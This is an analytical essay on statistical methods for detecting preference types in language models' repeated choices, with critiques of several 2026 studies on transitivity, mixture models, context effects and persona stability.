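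Some mixtures with finite utilities are also exceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe a family of them that includes the following two. In the first, half the calls choose each of two options, X and Y, over any other option 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. In the second, half the calls favour X and reject Y at those rates, and the other half do the reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both mixtures, however many other options there are, just as it would with a single indifferent type. If X and Y are two rights for AI systems, the first mixture contains a type that wants both and a type that wants neither, while each type in the second wants one.

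Zhang and colleagues consider such cases special enough to ignore in practice because they depend on exact symmetry. But when data are limited, the two mixtures are almost as hard to tell apart in nearly symmetric cases. If the weights are 51% and 49% instead of equal, the mixtures' shares differ by at most 1.6 percentage points on any pair. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, which gives a single share near 50% a standard error of 11 percentage points.

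Li and colleagues tested recovery in simulations with two, three or four types. Each option was a list of numbers, one for each type, and a type ranked the options by its own number. They trained a small language model by expectation-maximization to sort rankings by type. With three or four types and only two options per ranking, the model's accuracy stayed near chance even after training on 100,000 rankings. Its accuracy was much higher with longer rankings.

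This accuracy measures how often the fitted model assigns a single ranking to the right type, not how well it recovers the types' utilities. If the numbers in each list were unrelated, even an analyst who knew all three types could assign only about 58% of two-option rankings correctly, because the types often agree. The fitted model assigned only about a third correctly, so the difficulty of assigning single answers explains only part of the errors. The two-option rankings may also have identified the types poorly, or the training may have become stuck at a poor solution. The simulations don't separate these causes.

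A researcher could also offer larger menus in fresh calls. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that single choices from menus of two, three and four options can identify two Plackett–Luce types. The result assumes that each type's odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Most of the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested violated this assumption by a wide margin, so a researcher who fits a mixture this way could easily mistake the effect of a larger menu for a second type.

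Zhao and Xia's results also show that linking choices within one answer is useful, since a ranked list of the top three options is enough to identify two types. But a language model writing a ranking already has its first choice in context when it generates its second, and the same problem is worse across whole sessions.

### Sessions in which the model reads its answers

The researcher knows which answers came from the same session. Suppose there are two types, each of which can have any choice probability on any task. With two tasks per session, there are five unknowns (four probabilities and a weight) but only three free frequencies, because the frequencies of the four possible answer pairs must sum to one. With three tasks, there are seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. A researcher therefore needs at least three tasks per session to estimate two unrestricted types, and more to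 test whether the types fit.

This calculation assumes that a session's answers are independent once we know its type, which isn't true if the model copies its earlier answers.

The Pólya urn shows that copying can imitate stable types exactly. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Each answer is the letter on a ball drawn at random, which then goes back into the urn with another ball of the same letter. The first answer is A with probability 1/2. If it is A, the urn then has two A balls and one B ball, so the second answer is A with probability 2/3. After two A answers, the probability of B is 1/4, so the sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

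Now consider sessions that each have a fixed probability p of answering A, where p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of A, A, B is the integral of p²(1 − p) over that range, which is also 1/12. The match holds for every sequence. For a sequence with k A's and n − k B's, in any order, both processes give

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For the urn, the denominators run from 2 to n + 1, and the numerators count up from 1 separately for the A's and the B's. For the fixed types, the same expression is the integral of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

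The urn therefore reproduces the earlier example of continuous variation between sessions, in which every count from zero to ten A's was equally common and the answers to two tasks had a correlation of 0.33. A researcher who fitted a mixed logit model to the urn's answers would find lasting differences between sessions. Yet every session began with the same urn, and any preference a session had by the end came from its early answers.

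The economist James Heckman set out this distinction in 1981. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. This may be because they differ from other workers in some lasting way, which Heckman called heterogeneity, or because unemployment itself harmed their prospects, which is state dependence. The two explanations call for different remedies but can produce the same employment records.

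The order of the answers can sometimes reveal copying. If a researcher repeats the same task, A, A, B and A, B, A are equally likely under fixed types. A chooser that starts at random and then repeats its latest answer 80% of the time produces A, A, B in 8% of sessions and A, B, A in only 2%. But this test can't distinguish the urn from fixed types, because the urn responds to the number of earlier A's and not to their order.

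A chooser without types can imitate any other mixture of fixed types in the same way. Take the two equally common types from the ten-task example, which choose A 80% and 20% of the time. A chooser without types could answer A with probability 50% at first, 68% after one A and 76% after two. If it kept following the probabilities that the mixture implies, it would produce every sequence of answers with the same probability as the mixture. More sessions can't distinguish the two unless the researcher assumes that copying takes some simpler form.

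An experiment can distinguish fixed types from the urn. Researchers who study human employment can't run anything like it, but with a language model, a researcher can write a false first answer into the transcript and then present the next task. If the researcher writes A as the first answer in every session, uniformly distributed fixed types will still choose A 50% of the time on average, while the urn will choose it 67% of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model might react unusually to an answer that it wouldn't have given.

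### Repeating a task to measure error

Birnbaum objected to assuming that people draw a new preference for every choice. His true-and-error model assumes that a respondent has the same true preference on a task throughout a session and misreports it with probability e. True preferences can differ between sessions. The researcher presents each task twice per session, usually with other tasks in between.

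The two answers differ only if exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If 18% of sessions contain a reversal, the error rate is 10%. An error rate of 90% would also fit, but it would mean that respondents almost always misreport their preferences. The researcher can then use the error rate to estimate how common each preference is. Suppose 58% of all answers are A. If p is the share of sessions that truly prefer A, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) must equal 0.58, so p is 60%. If all sessions instead belonged to a single type that chose A at random 58% of the time, 49% of them would contain a reversal, not 18%.

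This method doesn't need the logit formula, and it has one built-in check, since reversals from A to B should be as common as reversals from B to A. But it assumes that the errors in the two answers are independent. People may forget their first answer while they work through the tasks in between, whereas a language model can still read its first answer in the same session, however many tasks the researcher inserts.

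Copying makes the estimated error rate too low. If the true error rate is 10% but the model copies its first answer half the time, only 9% of sessions will contain a reversal, and the researcher will estimate an error rate of 4.7%. Copying can also make an indifferent model appear to have stable types. If the model picks its first answer at random, then copies it 64% of the time and otherwise picks at random again, it will answer A twice in 41% of sessions, B twice in 41%, and give different answers in 18%. Two equally common types with a 10% error rate would produce the same percentages, so the built-in check won't reveal the mistake.

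Earlier answers can also make a model more likely to change its choice, as they did when most of Foster's models kept switching letters once they could see their previous choices. The true-and-error model can't produce reversals in more than half of sessions at any error rate, so a researcher who found that many could at least tell that the answers weren't independent.

### Branching from a shared opening

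Researchers need answers that share whatever might carry a type but can't influence one another. With a person, this would require going back to the same moment before every question. With a language model, a researcher can do it by saving the text:

1. Give the model a fixed prompt that doesn't mention the tasks, let it write an opening, and save the result. The opening might be a description of how it intends to make decisions, or its side of a short conversation.
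2. For each task, start a separate continuation from the saved opening. No continuation contains the answer to any other task.
3. Repeat each continuation several times, with each option listed first in half of the repeats.
4. Do the same with many other openings sampled from the same prompt.

No published study seems to apply this whole design to a language model's preferences, so the design remains a proposal. But its parts are simple, since anyone who can send a model a conversation history can send the same history many times.

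Let p(i) be the probability of choosing A on a given task after opening i, averaged over the two listing orders. The variance of an answer then splits in the same way as it did for listing order, into variance within openings and variance between them:

total variance = average of p(i) × [1 − p(i)] + variance of p(i)

The researcher observes shares instead of exact probabilities, and the shares vary by chance. With r repeats, assuming independent answers with the same probability, an unbiased estimate of the variance between openings is

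variance of the observed shares − average of [share × (1 − share)] / (r − 1)

Without the correction, 10% of an indifferent model's variance would appear to come from the openings with ten repeats per task. Balancing the listing order within each opening also prevents a position bonus from looking like a difference in preferences. However, alternating the order makes the formula slightly conservative, because the formula counts the difference between the two orders as noise.

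Branches distinguish cases that look the same in data from whole sessions. The first row below assumes that each opening fixes a type and that the model doesn't copy.

| Chooser | Correlation between two tasks in a session | Share of variance between openings in the branching design |
|---|---|---|
| Two types, choosing A 80% and 20% of the time | 0.36 | 36% |
| No types, copying as in the urn | 0.33 | 0% |
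| No types, no copying | 0 | 0% |

The urn's apparent types vanish because every branch starts with one ball of each letter.

A preference type should show up across tasks, so variance between openings on one task isn't yet evidence of one. An opening that mentions boats might make the model more likely to choose a kayak without affecting its other choices. The researcher should therefore check whether the openings that raise the probability of choosing A on one task also raise or lower the probabilities of particular options on other tasks. In the four-option example, the probabilities of choosing A over B and C over D would move together across openings in the first population and in opposite directions in the second. Sampling noise doesn't create such correlations, because each answer comes from its own branch.

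With enough repeats, the researcher can also see the spread of p(i) directly instead of inferring it from a mixture model. Two types would produce two clusters of openings, while continuous variation would also produce openings with values in between. For an open-weight model that answers with a single token, the token probabilities give p(i) without repeats. If the model reasons before it answers, each branch samples new reasoning, and any resulting variation counts as noise within the opening.

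A study with 100 openings, ten tasks and ten repeats would need only 10,000 answers, compared with the roughly 179,000 that Mazeika and colleagues collected for each model. It would cover far fewer outcomes, so it would be better suited to checking a few important preferences than to building a complete scale.

The choice of opening determines which types the study can find. If the opening were empty, every branch would be a fresh call, and there would be no variation between openings to measure. If the researcher wrote a different prompt for each opening, any differences might come from the prompts. Keeping the prompt fixed and letting the model write the rest of the opening isolates types that arise by chance under the same instructions. Some providers hide a model's reasoning, so researchers using those models can't save it as part of the opening.

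Heckman's distinction also changes a little here, because two sessions with the same weights and prompt can differ only in the text the sampler drew. A type that varies between them is therefore an effect of earlier text. If an opening contains the sentence "I value caution" and the model then chooses cautiously in every branch, it is in a sense staying consistent with what it wrote. The branching design separates the influence of text written before the first task from that of answers to the tasks. Only text written before the first task can make a session's preferences stable from its first answer to its last.

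A researcher could test how long an opening's influence lasts by inserting the same neutral text between every opening and its tasks. If the variance between openings shrank as the inserted text grew longer, the types would be temporary. Ordinary sessions are still more relevant for predicting what a model will do in a long conversation with a user, because the model's earlier answers will be in its context there too.

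## What mixture models find in one model's repeated choices

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture model to the repeated answers of individual language models. They argue that much of the inconsistency other researchers treat as noise comes from several orderings of the options, each of them consistent. Their results can show whether several orderings describe a language model's choices better than one does, but not whether any ordering lasts, because the data come from fresh calls and the mixture model draws a new ordering for every answer.

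The researchers tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks with 50 items each. Two of the tasks have correct answers: the model picks which of two US cities has more people, or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, it picks which of two jokes is funnier, or which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars, so the researchers could fit the same statistical model to people's answers.

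The researchers presented all 1,225 pairs of fifty items in both orders and under four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as a comedian judging jokes. They labelled the options with random letters and sampled repeated answers under each condition. Models trained to reason did so before answering.

### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which any single utility function with equal noise satisfies. They measured how far each of the 19,600 triples fell short of it and averaged the results. In the earlier example with shares of 92%, 63% and 74%, the shortfall is 18 percentage points, because the last share would have to be at least 92%.

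Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they estimated how much to expect. They scored each item by its average share of wins against the other 49, then fitted a curve on which the probability of choosing an item never falls as its lead in score grows. Choice probabilities from such a curve always satisfy the strong form. They simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and compared their shortfalls with the one in the real data. Win shares only approximate utilities, and their justification for the approximation assumes that the utilities are fairly close together.

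The real shortfall was larger for nearly every combination of model and task. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess was statistically significant every time, but its typical size for a model and task ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 on cities) to 9 points (OLMo 3 on pedestrians).

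Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these choices is too strong, because their test assumes equal noise on every option. Mazeika and colleagues, whom they cite as an example of the single-ordering view, let the noise differ between options, and their model can violate the strong form of transitivity. The athlete cycle would count against that model too if it isn't due to sampling error, but it is one triple chosen as an illustration.

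Another problem with the test within fixed orders is that it brings back the position bonus that pooling the orders removes. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and the first-listed option gets a bonus of 4. (GPT-4o's bonus between identical portfolios was over 5.) If the researcher always lists A before B and C, and B before C, the model will choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C only 50%. This violates the strong form badly, even though the model has one set of utilities. With both orders pooled, the shares are 44%, 44% and 25%, and the violation disappears. The main test pools the orders, but it also pools the wordings, so neither test removes both influences. A test that fixed the wording and pooled the two orders would remove both.

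The random letters may also affect the choices. As printed, the sampling algorithm draws two letters for each pair and reuses them under every wording and order. A model that tends to choose the letter Z, as Nemotron did in Foster's experiments, could favour one item in some pairs because of its letter. Chawla and colleagues mention that they could repeat the test with fixed letters, but they concentrate on wording and order.

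### Fitting several orderings

In the fitted model, each component k has a weight w(k), a Bradley–Terry score u(k, i) for every item i, and a chance α(k) of answering at random:

P(A over B) = Σₖ w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−[u(k, A) − u(k, B)]))]

The mixture model includes random answers because language models often refuse hard ethical choices or say that they are picking at random. A large enough utility gap can always overcome a low scale, but it can't overcome random answers. If α is 0.2, a component chooses even an overwhelmingly better option only 90% of the time.

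The researchers allowed up to five components and used a prior that lets the weights of unneeded ones shrink towards zero. They then summarised the weights by their effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σₖ w(k) × ln w(k))

Two equally weighted components give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. With five components the maximum is 5. The measure depends only on how evenly the weight is spread, so two equally weighted components count as 2 whether they disagree about one city or have opposite rankings.

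| Chooser | Pedestrians | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

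Asterisks mark fits that did not converge well enough to meet the researchers' own standard. The effective number of components is above 1.5 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Only DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen 2.5 have several components on every task, and a model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Gemma 4, for example, has a single ordering of pedestrians but about three of jokes.

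People's answers about the pedestrians split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues don't label the third. The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, so they don't show that 26% of people consistently protect high-status pedestrians.

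Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 has two components that resemble neither of the main human ones. One of Gemma 3's components spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The two models' overall rankings correlate at only 0.06. The researchers credit Gemma 4's greater size and newer training, but because the models differ in both, comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

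They also compared the components of different models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have dissimilar overall rankings of the pedestrians, but some of their components agree. With five components in each model, there are 25 pairs to compare, so a few would agree somewhat by chance.

### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

Because extra components nearly always improve the fit, Chawla and colleagues also tested the mixture's predictions. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four of them and predicted the choice shares in the fifth. They compared the mixture with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and with a model that combined a single ordering with random answers. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as both, with the largest gains on pedestrians and half-lives.

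This is the study's best evidence that a single Bradley–Terry ordering misses something systematic, because the pattern carries over to unseen pairs. It is less clear that the missing part is a second ordering. The researchers report little or no gain on jokes and cities, which they attribute to those fits having close to one component. But the effective number of components averages 2.3 on cities, almost the same as the 2.4 on half-lives, and OLMo 3 has nearly five on cities. The size of the gain evidently doesn't follow the number of components.

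The comparison also left out the closest alternative, a single utility function with a different variance for each option, which might have predicted the held-out pairs just as well.

### What a component could be

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", trained on the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. They mean only that the model behaves as if it had several orderings, and make no claim about mechanism. They interpret the components on the moral task as coherent systems of value.

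The factual tasks make it hard to generalise the reading of components as moral outlooks, since questions about half-lives don't involve values. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but in two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, it ranks third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York. In the largest component it ranks 41st. Qwen 2.5 makes similar mistakes about Louisville. The researchers call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. If mistakes about Denver can produce components, so can an unstable opinion about one kind of pedestrian. An auditor who saw only the effective number of components couldn't tell such an opinion from a clash of moral outlooks.

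Confusion about single items could also inflate the number of components. Each component ranks all 50 cities, so if a model sometimes misplaces Denver and, independently, sometimes misplaces Louisville, a complete description needs four orderings. With a third unstable city it needs eight, which is more than the five the researchers allowed. Hancock and Buckell found the same difficulty with latent classes that bundle separate attributes.

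Four of the fits have effective numbers above 4, including DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on pedestrians. Weights of 26%, 22%, 20%, 17% and 15% would give about that value. When a fit spreads its weight almost evenly over all the available components, probably either it needs more components or the language model's preferences vary continuously and the components are just dividing up the range.

These fits are also the least reliable. The researchers generated artificial data from their own model, fitted it again and compared the results with the true values. They report good recovery with up to four components and worse recovery with five, although the sweep they describe covers one, two, three and five components, not four. The correlation between recovered and true scores was 1.00 with one component and 0.95 with five, with most of the error in the low-weight components. Recovery also failed when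 random answers dominated, and when there were many components with similar scores. The procedure can therefore usually find a mixture when there is one, but this test did not cover data from a single utility function with unequal noise, or from a model that strongly favors certain letters.

For some of the models, the components can't be types that the sampler draws afresh for each call. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 answered without a separate reasoning stage, so calls with the same prompt can't belong to different types. Yet Qwen 2.5 has an effective number of 4.48 on half-lives, so its components must summarise something else, such as differences between the wordings and orders that the fit pools, or choice probabilities that don't follow any single scale. For example, if a model ranked jokes one way when told to act as a comedian and another way otherwise, the pooled fit could find two components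 even though the model had only one ordering under each prompt. The researchers repeated their transitivity test within fixed prompts, but they don't report mixture fits for those prompts.

A real mixture is more plausible for the reasoning models, because two calls with the same prompt can follow different lines of argument. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking the components against the topics in the reasoning texts or against the model's internal activations. They acknowledge that the components have no independent validation yet.

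They also acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from correlated noise, which is a serious alternative for the pedestrians. Each pedestrian combines a type of person with a crossing signal, so many pairs share a feature. Let A be a doctor crossing on red, B a doctor crossing on green and C an executive crossing on green. Suppose their mean utilities, as candidates for sacrifice, are 0.6, 0.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the model wavers about doctors in general, the random terms of A and B will move together, say with a correlation of 0.9. The wavering then largely cancels when the model compares the two doctors, and

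P(A over B) = Φ(0.5 / √0.2) ≈ 87%

P(B over C) = Φ(0.1 / √2) ≈ 53%

P(A over C) = Φ(0.6 / √2) ≈ 66%

The strong form requires at least 87% for the last pair. In this example, how much the model favors doctors varies continuously from call to call, so the calls don't form separate groups for mixture components to represent.

The mixture often doesn't explain the violations. A single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies the strong form, yet all eight combinations where the fit settled on one component still showed significant excess violations within fixed prompts and orders. OLMo 3's average excess on half-lives was nearly 8 percentage points, one of the largest in the study. Across the 27 combinations with both figures reported, the correlation between the excess and the effective number is only about 0.3. Position bonuses may account for some of this, since the fit pools the two orders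 and the test within fixed conditions doesn't.

### A test of whether any mixture would do

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering could produce the choices, but not whether any mixture of orderings could. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, using five other models: GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the morally worse one. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as emotional harm, disloyalty and unfairness, at six levels of severity. The six levels and two listing orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer, with reasoning switched off.

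Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that the majority choices fitted one ranking. The language model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Thirteen sets (22%) were compatible with a mixture of orderings. A mixture of Bradley–Terry components is always a mixture of orderings, even with random answers added, so the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues used could not exactly reproduce the other 47 sets.

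But each of these sets has a single listing order, so a position bonus could be the cause here too. In the example with utilities of 0, 2 and 4, the three probabilities around the cycle sum to 0.88 + 0.88 + 0.50 = 2.26, and the triangle condition allows at most 2. In the real data, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

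When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. The researchers call this an artifact of aggregation, because for three of those models the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. They are right that an averaged ranking needn't describe the model's choices in any particular context. But averaging over the two orders is the standard way to remove a position bonus, so part of the improvement may be real. Averaging the two orders separately at each level of severity would show how much of it is.

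### Why portfolio choices look more orderly

These results seem to conflict with those of Buchanan and Foster, whose twelve models did well on transitivity when choosing portfolios. In an older study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) also found few violations when they gave ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models sets of five gambles, each with a stated prize and probability of winning. They collected 60,000 one-token answers and found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 of 600 tests, all in versions trained for conversation.

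| Study | Options | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios with stated return and risk | Consistent direction of preference, position bonus removed | Met in 86% to 100% of triples, depending on the model |
| Song and colleagues | Gambles with stated prize and probability | Weak form, or some mixture of orderings, both orders pooled | Substantial evidence of violation in 11 of 600 tests |
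| Wasson and colleagues | Descriptions of moral wrongs | Weak form, one order at a time | Met in 60% of sets |
| Wasson and colleagues | Descriptions of moral wrongs | Some mixture of orderings, one order at a time | Met in 22% of sets |
| Chawla and colleagues | Pedestrians, jokes, cities, isotopes | Strong form | Violated in nearly all combinations of model and task |

Much of the difference comes from how strict the tests are. Buchanan and Foster looked only at which portfolio was ahead in each pair. They scored a triple only if the model favoured a over b and b over c, or the reverse in both pairs, so a model that chose at random in each pair would still score 0.5. Choice shares of 92%, 63% and 74% pass their test but fail the strong form. Their results suggest that the strong form might well fail for portfolios, because adding an irrelevant third option considerably changed the strength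 of the models' preferences.

The options also affect how consistent a model's choices are. A portfolio in their study is two numbers, both printed in the prompt, so a model can apply the same rule to every pair. In a third of the comparisons in their triples, one portfolio was better on both numbers, and none of the open-weight models ever chose the worse one. Cities and isotopes can each be compared on a single number, but the model has to recall it, and may do so much less reliably for some items than for others. Pedestrians and jokes come with no numbers. Even with portfolios, transitivity fell to 0.89 for Gemma 2 and Ministral 3 under other wordings of the prompt.

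The answer format probably contributes less consistently. Buchanan and Foster read the scores behind the open-weight models' one-token answers, so sampling error could not create a cycle. Several of the models Chawla and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning first, which could also make their answers vary. However, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 violated the strong form without writing out their reasoning first.

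Both studies tested Gemma 4 31B. It scored 0.968 on transitivity with portfolios. On cities, Chawla and colleagues fitted its choices with a single ordering, yet 12% of its triples violated the strong form of transitivity. These results are compatible because a model can be consistent about which option is ahead and inconsistent about how far. Applying the same test to both data sets would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the options. This would require no new answers from the open-weight models that chose portfolios. If a single set of utilities lies behind the scores, the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and the researchers already have all three.

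## Differences between contexts, personas and models

Chawla and colleagues pooled different prompts in their fit, so some of the components they found may just be differences between those prompts. A researcher who records which prompt, persona or model produced each answer already knows the groups and doesn't need a mixture model to find them. The researcher still has to check whether each group has its own utilities, and whether those utilities hold from one conversation to the next.

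### The same choice in five kinds of writing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing when it made a choice. At the top of the prompt, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. After the two options, they told it to reason within that context. A neutral version gave only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it answered A or B. Five models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

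One experiment asked models which of two countries ranked higher on a trait. Four of the traits were matters of taste, such as which country "has better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers took each pair of contexts and compared the model's choices across all 105 pairs of countries, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for democracy and life expectancy.

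On Llama 3.3 70B they also tried two changes that shouldn't matter, rewording the prompt and changing the temperature. Rewording shifted the model's choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), whereas context had shifted them in 22 of 60 (37%). Changing the temperature shifted them in 8 of 150 (5%), which is no more than expected by chance. Thirty comparisons are too few to measure the effect of rewording precisely, but it was clearly smaller than the effect of context.

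The second experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and AI systems gaining computing power. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and fitted separate utilities for each context. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the outcomes range from a cure for Alzheimer's to nuclear war, so the correlation can be this high even if similar outcomes change order. Across models, contexts and outcomes, 22% of the rank differences were significant, and 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. Outcomes about human lives in different regions were among the least stable. For Qwen3, the correlation between their orders in the two least similar contexts was only 0.42.

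Exchange rates between outcomes also varied by context. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. They then divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the five models, was 2.47, so a model that valued one outcome twice as much as another in one context might value it nearly five times as much in a different context.

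The figure of 2.47 is the ratio between the two most extreme of the five contexts, so it overstates the usual change. A typical pair of contexts differed by a factor of about 1.55. Sampling error also inflates the figure. If context had no effect but each rate had a random error of about 20%, the largest of the five rates would still typically be 1.6 times the smallest. The errors would have to be about twice that size to produce a ratio of 2.47. The ratios also become erratic when an outcome's utility is close to zero, which may be why one pair in twenty changed more than 38-fold. The shifts in rank don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that context matters.

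| Model | Country comparisons that shifted | Average change in an outcome's rank, out of 50 | Rank changes that were significant | Median ratio of largest to smallest exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 2.7 | 12% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 1.5 | 17% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3.0 | 29% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 2.9 | 18% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 2.6 | 33% | 3.68 |

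The researchers call Claude the most context-sensitive model and the smaller Llama the least, and the exchange rates support this ordering. Claude's shifts were also significant nearly three times as often as Llama's, but the two models' ranks moved by almost the same amount, 2.6 and 2.7 places. A count of significant shifts depends on how noisy a model's choices are as well as how much its preferences change. Claude's choices may have been less noisy, which would make a shift of a given size easier to detect.

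Some of the shifts involve the outcomes that auditors worry about most. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would have missed this. The neutral prompt was also a poor guide to the average across contexts. On matters of taste, all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North under the neutral prompt than they did on average.

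Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. By their account, the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's own welfare.

A context resembles a preference type in some respects. Its effects recur in fresh calls and have a direction, since all five models moved towards the Global South in the video script. The same broad patterns appeared when the models answered with a single token, so the reasoning text isn't the only cause. But the utilities may not be the model's own. A video blog script is written in the user's voice, and the model may choose what it expects such a user to say. The researchers leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. One way to start testing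 this would be to ask the model, in each context, what a typical writer would choose, and see whether its own choices ever differ.

### Assigned personas

A persona prompt explicitly specifies who the model should be. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a persona with high, moderate or low signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or no persona. They wrote each persona in three formats with the same content and ran every combination about 50 times in separate conversations. The model described a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the description without seeing the persona prompt.

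The study measured symptoms rather than utilities. The models never chose between outcomes, so the results can't show that a persona has preferences, but they do show how much of a model's behaviour a persona can determine. The average self-report score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The table divides the variance of the scores by source.

| Source of variance | Self-report, separate conversations | Rated text, separate conversations | Self-report, during long conversations | Rated text, during long conversations |
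|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 80.3% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Conversation | – | – | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Turn | – | – | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | 6.8% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |

In separate conversations, the persona explains about 90% of the variance. The researchers attribute the unexplained 7% to differences between conversations with identical prompts, and conclude that personas are very stable.

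The first figure depends heavily on the choice of personas. The low and high personas sit near opposite ends of the scale, so the differences between personas are large relative to the other variation. If the study had included only the moderate and high personas, with the same averages and spreads, persona would have accounted for about 71% of the variance in self-reports.

The unexplained 7% includes some effects of prompt format as well as differences between identical conversations. The statistical model assumes that a prompt format raises or lowers every persona's score equally, but the formats had opposite effects on different personas. Describing the persona with numerical ratings gave the lowest average for the moderate persona (15.1, against 21.1 for the plain text version) and the highest for the high persona (30.1 against 28.2). These effects largely cancel in the row for prompt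 format and are counted in the unexplained part instead. For the moderate persona alone, differences between the three formats account for about 40% of the variance in self-reports. To count as a stable type, a persona should keep its scores when the wording changes, and the moderate persona did so only roughly.

In a second experiment, the models held 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner and filled in the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. The average self-report of each assigned persona moved by no more than 0.2 points. Ratings of the text changed much more, falling from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The researchers point out that the topic may have drifted or the raters may have judged longer texts differently, so the fall may not mean that the persona faded. A simple explanation for the steady self-reports is that the model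 could still read the persona description whenever it filled in the questionnaire.

For self-reports, the conversation row is twice as large as the unexplained part. Stable types that differ between sessions could contribute to this, but so could the particular combination of persona, model and format, because each conversation had only one of each. To find types that arise by chance under the same instructions, the researchers would have to compare conversations that shared all three.

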